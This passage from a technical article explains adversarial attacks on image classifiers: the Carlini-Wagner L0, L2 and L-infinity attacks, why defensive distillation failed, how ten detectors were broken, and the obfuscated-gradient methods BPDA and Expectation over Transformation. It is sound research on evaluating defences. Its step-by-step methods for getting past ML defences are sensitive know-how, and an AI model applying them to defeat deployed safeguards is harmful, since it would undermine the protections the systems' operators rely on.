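| Amount by which the target's probability falls short of 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
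| Gap between logits | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Gap between logits, smoothed | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

The paper's cross-entropy and logarithm formulas both contain errors, so they can't be used as printed to repeat the comparison. Minimising the first would push the image away from the target class, and the second takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

With a change of variables, attacks using cross-entropy needed about 25% more distortion than those using the gap between logits. Attacks using the gap between probabilities had a lower average distortion than either, at 3.22, but that average includes only the 44% that succeeded, which were probably the easier ones.

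The change of variables itself contributed little. With the gap between logits as the objective, projected descent did slightly better on average than the change of variables (3.41 compared with 3.47). Clipped descent was clearly worse.

The losses based on probabilities do badly because no single c suits them for the whole search. The target's logit rises almost linearly from an image to its adversarial example, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start and steep near the boundary.

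Suppose only two classes matter. The target's logit is 10 below the other class's at the original image, rises steadily relative to it as the image changes, and equals it after a change of size 1. The gap between the logits then has a constant slope of 10, and a c of 0.2 is enough to reach the boundary. The target's probability starts at about 0.00005, and its slope rises from about 0.0005 to 2.5 at the boundary. With a low c, the distance term outweighs the weak early slope and the attack stalls near the original image. Getting past that point takes a c of about 160. At the boundary, the loss term's slope is then about 200 times the distance term's, so the attack does little to keep the change small.

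The difference was even greater on the real networks. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about 500,000. For the loss based on a probability of 0.5, the average c was 10⁶.

They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it doesn't fit as well. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is the target's probability minus 1, so its magnitude is close to its maximum when that probability is tiny. This may be why cross-entropy succeeded every time, unlike the three losses that use the probabilities directly. Carlini and Wagner's talk uses 1 minus the target's probability as its introductory example of a loss. This loss is easy to understand, but its gradient is near zero at the start, as it is for the losses that often failed.

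### The L0 attack

In L0, a pixel that moves by 0.001 counts as much as one that goes from black to white, so the distortion has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner get around this by running the L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack.
2. For each pixel, multiply the change by the gradient of f at that pixel. This estimates how much the pixel contributes to fooling the network.
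3. Return the pixel that contributes least to its original value, and keep it there for the rest of the attack.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels. Repeat until it fails, then return the last example that worked.

The attack estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient at that pixel, then restores the pixel that contributes least to its original value. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 where the gradient has size 0.01, and another has changed by 0.1 where the gradient has size 2. Their contributions are 0.005 and 0.2, so the attack restores the first pixel even though it changed more. A simpler rule, which restores the pixel that has changed least, produced examples with 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

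JSMA works in the opposite direction, adding changed pixels and usually turning each fully on. The Carlini-Wagner attack starts from a complete adversarial example and restores pixels to their original values where it can. The pixels that stay changed can take any value. They may still not be the smallest possible set, because the attack never reconsiders a pixel it has restored.

Running the L2 attack so many times would be slow, so each round starts from the previous round's solution. The attack also replaces the binary search with a quicker method, starting with a very small c, such as 10⁻⁴, and doubling it until the L2 attack succeeds. Carlini's code saves more time by restoring several pixels per round. For example, if 100 pixels have changed, it restores up to three at once.

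### The L-infinity attack

L-infinity distortion has a gradient almost everywhere, but it is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the distance term reduces the first change but not the second, which f may increase at the same time. After the next step, the second pixel may have the larger change, and gradient descent can go back and forth between the two without making progress.

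The attack therefore replaces the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ (tau):

c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

If τ is 0.45, changes of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 give a penalty of 0.05 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.09. Gradient descent now reduces the first two changes together and leaves the third alone.

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack gets every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the example it has just found. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ. At this rate, τ takes about 17 rounds to reach 0.16, the attack's average distortion on MNIST, and about 41 rounds to reach 0.013, the average on CIFAR-10. The attack chooses c by doubling, as in the L0 version.

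### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on small convolutional networks for MNIST (99.5% accuracy) and CIFAR-10 (80%), and on Inception v3 for ImageNet. They used the first 1,000 test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. The table gives the average distortion for a random target class, again with success rates below 100% in brackets. The two versions of JSMA differ in whether they use gradients of the logits or of the probabilities.

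| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA, logits | 56 | 58 | (0%) |
| L0 | JSMA, probabilities | 45 | 110 | (0%) |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L-infinity | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| L-infinity | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

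The three new attacks always reached the target class, even when it was the hardest one to reach. They had the same success rate against defensive distillation, the defence the paper tests. An attack counted as successful no matter how much it changed the input, so the amount of distortion is more informative than the success rate.

The improvement is largest in L0, where even the better version of JSMA changes about three to four times as many pixels. An ImageNet photograph has 114 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit, so the 410 changed pixels are only about 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% for MNIST.

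DeepFool can't target a particular class, so a fair comparison of L2 distortion uses the Carlini-Wagner attack's results for the easiest wrong class. DeepFool's average distortion was 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, compared with 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The MNIST average of 1.76 for a random target is about half the 3.47 in the comparison of losses. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The difference shouldn't affect the ranking of the losses, since all seven were tested the same way.

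In L-infinity, the iterative gradient sign attack was almost as good as the new attack. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest wrong class as the target, it was better, with an average distortion of 0.0078 compared with 0.0092. The two attacks tied at 0.004 in the same test on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result contradicts the paper's claim that the new attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones. One reason may be that τ falls by 10% at a time, so the new attack can miss smaller improvements. The new attack had a clearer advantage with harder targets. When the target was the class to which Inception v3 assigned the lowest probability, the new attack needed a distortion of 0.01, compared with 0.03 for iterative gradient sign.

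Carlini and Wagner also write that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes a value by one level out of 255. Their averages support this only for the easiest wrong class, which took a change of about one level (0.004). A random target took about 1.5 levels and the least likely class about 2.5. All of these changes are still very hard to see.

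Closer adversarial examples can also correct a misleading impression of what a network has learned. Papernot and colleagues had used JSMA to alter a black image so that the network classified it as each of the ten digits, and some of the results, such as the 0 and the 2, were recognisable. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attacks, none of the digits was recognisable, which suggests that the network doesn't need anything like a digit's shape. It classified the unmodified black image as a 1 and an unmodified white one as an 8.

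### How close the attack comes to the smallest change

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest change that would fool the network. They used Reluplex, a program that can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input. They started with an example from the Carlini-Wagner attack, then used binary search to narrow the gap between the distance to the closest known example and the largest distance that Reluplex had proved safe.

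Such proofs take so much computation that the researchers had to use a small MNIST network with 72 hidden units. They took ten images and tried all nine wrong classes for each, which gave 90 cases. For L-infinity distortion, Reluplex finished 38 of them within the time limit. In these cases, the attack's distortion averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On average, the minimum was about 12% below what the attack had found.

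In some cases the attack was much further off, and the closest adversarial example had 30% or 40% less distortion than the one it found. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and reached a poor local minimum. Restarting from random nearby points didn't help much, which casts some doubt on the original attack's use of this remedy. A small step towards the true minimum did fix the problem, but an attacker wouldn't know which way to step.

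These results support using the attack to compare networks by average distortion. They are weaker evidence about any single image, where the smallest change that fools the network may be much smaller than the one the attack finds. They also come from one tiny network and only the cases Reluplex could finish, which may not be typical.

### Computing cost and later use

The L2 and L-infinity attacks typically take 10 to 100 times as much computation as earlier attacks for the same norms, and about 10 times as much as iterative gradient sign. The L0 attack takes 2 to 10 times as long as Carlini and Wagner's version of JSMA, which they had made 50 times faster. They don't publish exact times because some of their programs attack many images in parallel and others don't, so the comparison would be unfair. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, so the running time would hardly deter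 an attacker who already has the network.

The amount of computation matters more for a defender who wants to use the attack in adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples at every training step. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls the Carlini-Wagner attack the state of the art for low L2 distortion but impractical for adversarial training. It proposes a faster attack, DDN, designed to find similarly small changes in far fewer iterations.

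Faster attacks now outperform the originals when computation is limited. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks combined, with 100% for a perfect match. DDN shared first place in L2 on CIFAR-10, with 92.9%. The L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 62.5%, among the five worst for that norm. The limit on passes put it at a disadvantage, since most implementations run 10,000 steps by default and repeat the search for several values of c.

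Some researchers still use the L2 attack. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) runs it alongside AutoAttack, a standard set of four newer attacks. But *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) assembles seven methods for finding the smallest change and includes none of the Carlini-Wagner attacks. Their loss, the difference between logits, has remained in wider use than the attacks. Cinà and colleagues list it as one of three losses that most current attacks use, and another is a rescaled version of it.

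## Defensive distillation and why it failed

Carlini and Wagner developed their attacks to test defensive distillation, one of the few defences of the time that seemed to give strong protection. Existing attacks almost never succeeded against it. Their low success rate could mean that the network had no adversarial examples near its inputs, which would make it robust, or only that the attacks were unable to find them.

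### Training at one temperature and running at another

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. The large network labels the training data with its output probabilities, and the smaller network learns from those labels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) gave both networks the same architecture because they wanted robustness rather than compression.

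The defence also changes the softmax function by dividing every logit by a constant T, called the temperature:

softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

Ordinary networks use T = 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 10. The order stays the same, so the temperature doesn't affect which class the network predicts.

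Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a teacher network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

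A soft label contains more information than an ordinary one. For a badly written 7, the teacher might give a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1. Papernot and colleagues argued that such labels stop the second network from fitting individual training images too closely, so that its output changes more smoothly with its input. They also showed that if the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature shrinks the gradients of the probabilities. They expected this benefit to remain after the temperature was set back to T = 1, since the weights don't change, but said the point needed further analysis.

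Defensive distillation looked very effective when it was first tested. The test used JSMA, with a limit of 112 changed pixels, to push 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 towards each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at temperature T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The protection also seemed to grow with the temperature. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5 and 1.34% at T = 20.

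Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tried the fast gradient sign method on MNIST. The attack's success rate fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at T = 100.

Papernot and colleagues tried to measure robustness itself, which they defined as the average size of the smallest change that fools the network. On MNIST, this average rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at a distillation temperature of T = 20. But they estimated the smallest change with JSMA, so these figures measure how many pixels JSMA needed, and the true minimum could be much lower. They also thought the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any model and because they saw no clear way for an attacker to adapt.

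### Why the gradients vanished

Training at T = 100 adjusts the weights until the logits, divided by 100, give confident, correct answers. The logits therefore end up about 100 times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of each image's logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. The last step of distillation removes the division by 100, but the logits stay large.

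Suppose there are two classes, and an ordinary network gives the right class a logit 5 higher than the wrong one. The wrong class then has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.0067. A network distilled at T = 100 needs a gap of 500 to produce the same probability during training. At T = 1, that gap gives the wrong class a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the wrong class's probability to 0 and the right class's to 1.

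| Network | Logit gap | T | Probability of wrong class | Gradient for the right class's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 1 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 |
| Distilled, in training | 500 | 100 | 0.0067 | −0.000067 |
| Distilled, in use | 500 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the right class, which an untargeted attack tries to increase. The backward pass starts from this number, so if it is 0, the gradient for every pixel is 0 too. The sign of 0 is 0, so the fast gradient sign method then returns the original image.

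Papernot and colleagues had measured the same effect. On CIFAR-10, distillation at T = 100 increased the number of test images with an average gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother around its inputs.

Larger logits alone don't make a network harder to fool. If distillation only multiplied every logit by 100, the gap in the example would grow from 5 to 500. But each change to a pixel would also move the gap 100 times as far, so the boundary between the classes would stay where it was.

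Later experiments support this explanation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that on two of their three datasets, most fast gradient sign examples made on distilled networks were identical to the original images. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, trained one network at a high temperature without a teacher, then ran it at T = 1. This network matched the full defence in both accuracy and resistance to attack, which suggests that the soft labels contributed little.

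### Failures that rounding doesn't explain

According to Carlini and Wagner, rounding stopped L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities, which Papernot and colleagues ran against distilled networks. The original JSMA also failed, even though it uses logits and rounding therefore doesn't affect it.

Carlini and Wagner explain that this version of JSMA treats every logit as equally important. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but raises the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, even though the network is still very unlikely to predict that class. They argue that distillation makes this flaw worse by making the logits larger. Larger logits can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every logit by 100 would not change the signs that JSMA checks or its ranking of the pixels. Distillation must also change how the logits respond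 to pixel changes relative to one another.

Dividing the logits by T before the softmax restores a usable gradient for the fast gradient sign method, but the attack still failed. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

Later work found that whether the gradient vanishes depends on the loss. In a targeted attack, the gradient of the loss with respect to the target class's logit is that class's probability minus 1. On a distilled network that probability is 0, so the gradient is −1 and doesn't vanish. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that distilled networks were about as vulnerable as other networks to a targeted gradient sign attack, and Katzir and Elovici used this calculation to explain the result.

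This doesn't fully explain the difference, because Carlini and Wagner's version also aimed for a target class. The scoring may explain part of it. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured how often the network still gave the right answer, while Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it reached its target, which a single step often fails to do even on an undefended network. The software may matter too. A program that computes the target's probability separately gets 0 and then has to take the logarithm of 0, while one that combines the two calculations gets the correct gradient of −1. The same problem could also be why L-BFGS, another targeted attack, got stuck.

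Katzir and Elovici argue much more broadly that a defence can block targeted attacks only by destroying the network's ability to learn, because these attacks use the same kind of gradient as training. Their argument applies to defences that remove the gradient. A defence can also leave the gradient intact and increase the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as adversarial training tries to do.

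### Repairing the old attack

The first attack to break defensive distillation needed only small changes to JSMA. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by the temperature T before computing the probabilities and their gradients, so the gradients no longer vanished. They also ranked pixels by a difference instead of a product, and searched single pixels instead of pairs, which made the search much faster.

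On MNIST, the repaired attack reached its target 96.4% of the time against a network distilled at T = 100, and changed 36.4 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image. Against an undefended network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks. But the 96.4% success rate shows that distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. The two researchers advise anyone who sees an attack fail against a new defence to find out why, since the obstacle may be superficial and easy for an attacker to get around.

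### The full attacks

The attacks described in the previous section avoid the rounding problem because their loss is computed from the gap between logits, before softmax. Carlini and Wagner ran all three against networks distilled at T = 100, and each attack produced the target class on every image. The table compares the average distortion for a random target class on these networks with the earlier results for undefended networks.

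| Norm | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". This is fair for MNIST, where the L2 distortion rose by 25%, but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L-infinity distortions rose by about 80%. Even so, an L-infinity distortion of 0.023 changes each pixel value by at most about 6 levels out of 255.

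The strongest evidence against defensive distillation comes from varying the temperature. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each one with both JSMA and their own L2 attack. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. But raising the temperature did not move the adversarial examples further away, since the correlation between temperature and the average L2 distance to them was −0.05.

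### Attacking through an undefended network

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an undefended network and gave them to the distilled one, using κ to set how confidently the undefended network had to misclassify them.

They first tried this on two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the MNIST training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder and required a larger change to the image, but it did not prevent the attack.

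*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote, reports a similar result with a simpler attack. The fast gradient sign method failed when the researchers ran it directly on distilled MNIST networks, but it succeeded at all three temperatures they tried (5, 10 and 100) when they ran it on an undistilled surrogate trained on the target's answers. They call this kind of defence "gradient masking" because it hides the directions in which the model is sensitive without making the model less sensitive to them. Ross and Doshi-Velez also found that distilled networks generally did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse, against adversarial examples made on other models.

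This contradicts premise 1 of the argument for hiding a model, that an attacker needs the gradient of the target's own loss. Here the attacker still needed a gradient, but could get it from another network. Carlini and Wagner's experiment doesn't show that an attacker can succeed without knowing the architecture, because the distilled network has the same architecture as the ordinary one.

Carlini and Wagner recommend this experiment as a general test of defences, alongside a strong direct attack. The tester makes adversarial examples on an undefended model, increases κ, and checks whether the defended model makes the same mistakes. The test works even when a defence blocks gradients completely. If the examples transfer while direct attacks fail, the defence has probably only hidden the gradient. If they don't transfer, there may still be other adversarial examples close to the original inputs.

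### The same effect in later work

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accept that both attacks broke the original method, acknowledge its "numerical instabilities", and propose a new version. This version keeps the temperature at 1 when measuring the teacher's uncertainty and when running the second network, and it adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. On MNIST, direct attacks and attacks transferred from surrogates fooled the new model at comparable rates, which suggests that it relies less on hidden gradients. Some adversarial examples still fooled it, and its accuracy on unaltered digits was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network.

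Some researchers still use defensive distillation. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) reports that it reduced attack success rates by 38%. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model became more robust or the attack became less effective. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, cites Carlini's work as evidence that distillation is not enough by itself and recommends combining it with other defences.

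In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) rediscovered the effect of temperature without the distillation. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 at T = 100 and attacked it at T = 1, allowing changes of up to 8 levels out of 255. Its robust accuracy was 94.29% under 20 steps of untargeted PGD, but only 37.32% under a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. A network trained at the usual temperature scored 0% and 19.19%, respectively. Attacking at T = 1 makes the gradients vanish when the logits were trained at T = 100, although Xuan and colleagues believe it leaves the gradients at full strength. They concede that the network isn't robust to targeted attacks.

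A tester can avoid the problem by using a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) take the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, and divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, with the first class correct, this gives 1.5/3.0 = 0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 gives 150/300, which is also 0.5, so larger logits no longer weaken the attack.

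## Testing defences after Carlini and Wagner

Testing a model with attacks gives an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and that limit can only fall as researchers find better attacks. If an attack fools the model on 60% of test images, its robust accuracy is at most 40%. If the attack fools it on only 5%, the limit is 95%, but a better attack may fool the model far more often. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that the attacker therefore has the easier job, because finding one way past a defence is easier than showing that there is none.

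A failed attack is better evidence of a defence's robustness if the attacker knew as much as possible about the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack against it. Between 2017 and 2020, three papers re-tested 32 published defences and detectors, using adaptive attacks wherever simpler ones failed. Only two were as robust as their inventors had claimed.

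### Ten detectors

By 2017, nobody had found a reliable way to classify adversarial examples correctly, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker:

- one who doesn't know that there is a detector, and runs the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on the classifier alone;
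- one who knows everything, including the detector's weights;
- one who knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data.

Six of the ten defences did much worse than their inventors had reported, even against the attacker who was unaware of them. Metzen and colleagues, for example, attached a small detecting network to the inner layers of a classifier. It caught 99% of adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of those made with the L2 attack and flagged 28% of ordinary images.

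Other detectors held up until the attacker took them into account. Gong and colleagues' detector, a separate network, caught 98% of adversarial digits on MNIST. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class for "adversarial". The logit of the extra class is

(D(x) + 1) · (the classifier's highest logit)

where D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. Suppose the classifier's logits are 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0. If D(x) is 0.5, the extra class gets 6.0 and wins. If D(x) is −0.5, it gets 2.0 and loses. Any image that the combined network puts in an ordinary class has therefore also passed the detector, and the L2 attack can run on the combined network without further changes. It succeeded every time. The average distortion was 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the classifier alone.

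One detector depended on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial digits differ from natural ones in the directions along which natural digits vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to MNIST's black borders, where pixels are almost always 0 in a natural digit but become slightly positive under an ordinary attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such borders.

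The most successful detector, by Feinman and colleagues, ran the classifier many times on each image, switching off random units each time, and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. It caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner first tried the same method of adding an extra class, and the detector still caught 60%, so it would have seemed a fairly good defence if they had stopped testing there.

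The attack had failed because the detector's score comes from probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of c suited the whole search. The weaker losses in Carlini and Wagner's original comparison had the same problem. Carlini and Wagner then added up the ordinary loss over several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for an image that fooled all the copies. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people might begin to notice the changes, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where the changes were still invisible.

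Carlini and Wagner consider this defence the only one of the ten defences that they did not completely break. To get past it, an image has to fool many random versions of the network at once. This is nearly as hard as fooling a network whose weights the attacker doesn't have, so knowing the weights helped the attacker less than usual.

Hiding the weights as well would have added little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the randomised network on different parts of the MNIST training data and made adversarial examples on one of them. These examples fooled the second copy 90% of the time, and 15% more distortion raised the rate to 98%. They ran a similar test on a classifier that Grosse and colleagues had trained with an extra class for adversarial examples. An attacker without its weights succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended classifier, and needed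 4% more distortion.

Carlini and Wagner end the paper with advice for anyone proposing a defence. They mostly recommend using strong iterative attacks, trying an adaptive attack and testing on more than MNIST, since most of the detectors that helped on MNIST helped much less on CIFAR-10. They also want researchers to report both the share of adversarial examples a detector catches and the share of ordinary images it wrongly flags. A detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never raises a false alarm, or useless if it raises them constantly. Finally, they ask researchers to publish their code, which the inventors of seven of the ten detectors had not done.

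### Obfuscated gradients

Researchers started testing against stronger attacks, and new defences soon appeared that seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine included every defence at the conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof.

Seven of the nine defences relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Such a defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. A defence can obfuscate gradients in three ways.

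Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change the string, so the gradient is zero. Numerical errors like those in defensive distillation can have the same effect.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defence changes the network or the image at random on every run, so the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next.

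Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long calculations. Some defences process an image repeatedly, feeding each result into the next round. If every round halves the gradient, 100 rounds shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

### A stand-in for the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues attack shattered gradients with a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the part that has no useful derivative with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

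Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image, and the classifier's score is 5 times the rounded value. At a pixel value of 0.42, the rounded value is 0.4 and the score is 2.0. Raising the pixel to 0.43 doesn't change the score, so the true gradient is 0. But rounding changes a pixel only slightly, so the attacker can ignore it on the backward pass. The gradient is then 5, so raising the pixel by 0.1 should raise the score by 0.5. When the attacker raises the pixel to 0.52, the defence rounds it to 0.5 and the score rises to 2.5.

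The approximation is rarely this accurate, but its errors tend to even out over many steps. However, the forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

Thermometer encoding needs a different stand-in, because its output looks nothing like its input. For the k-th of ten digits, the researchers use the pixel value minus k/10, kept between 0 and 1. A pixel of 0.66 gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding every value up gives the original code. (The paper has the values rounded down, which would turn them all into zeros.)

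BPDA succeeds with an approximate gradient, which is further evidence against relying on premise 2 of the argument for hiding a model. But the attackers knew the classifier's weights and only had to approximate the part of the calculation that blocked them.

### Averaging over randomness

Against a random defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Athalye had developed this method earlier, with other colleagues, under the name Expectation over Transformation. If t is a random transformation of the image, the attack uses the fact that

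∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by running the defence several times and averaging the gradients.

Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 1, and on each run the randomness adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. A single run gives either 4 or −2, so it has the wrong sign half the time. Averaging ten runs reduces this to about 17%, and averaging 100 runs reduces it to less than 0.1%.

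Athalye and colleagues defeated stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in each layer, by averaging gradients over ten runs at each step of the attack. Its inventors had tested it only with single-step attacks. Another defence resized each image by a random amount and then added random padding. Its inventors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Averaging over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten trials.

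The paper proposes a change of variables to overcome vanishing and exploding gradients, similar in spirit to the tanh formula in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attacker searches only among images that the defence would leave unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the defence's long calculation.

### Results for the nine defences

The table gives the accuracy under the new attacks. The L-infinity limit was 0.031, or about 8 levels out of 255, except for cascade adversarial training, where it was 0.015.

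| Defence | Type of obfuscated gradient | Dataset | Norm | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | L2 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | L-infinity | 0% |
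| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | L2 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven obfuscating defences as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the most similar one that an image generator can produce. The researchers found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would let through unchanged. The real version often fails to find them, so the attack that worked in practice succeeded only 45% of the time.

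Guo and colleagues had tested the input transformations, which include compressing the image and rebuilding it from patches of clean images, against attackers who didn't know about them. The strongest versions had kept accuracy above 60%, but an informed attacker reduced it to 0%. According to a footnote, the defence may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it chooses and joins the patches. That would be a benefit of secrecy, but the claim rests on a private conversation with the inventors, and the paper doesn't test it.

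Two of the defences added no protection when the researchers combined them with adversarial training. PixelDefend gave no extra robustness, and thermometer encoding reduced it. The combination of thermometer encoding and adversarial training had shown 80% robust accuracy under its inventors' own attack, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The network had not learned to resist strong attacks because the attack used in its training was weak.

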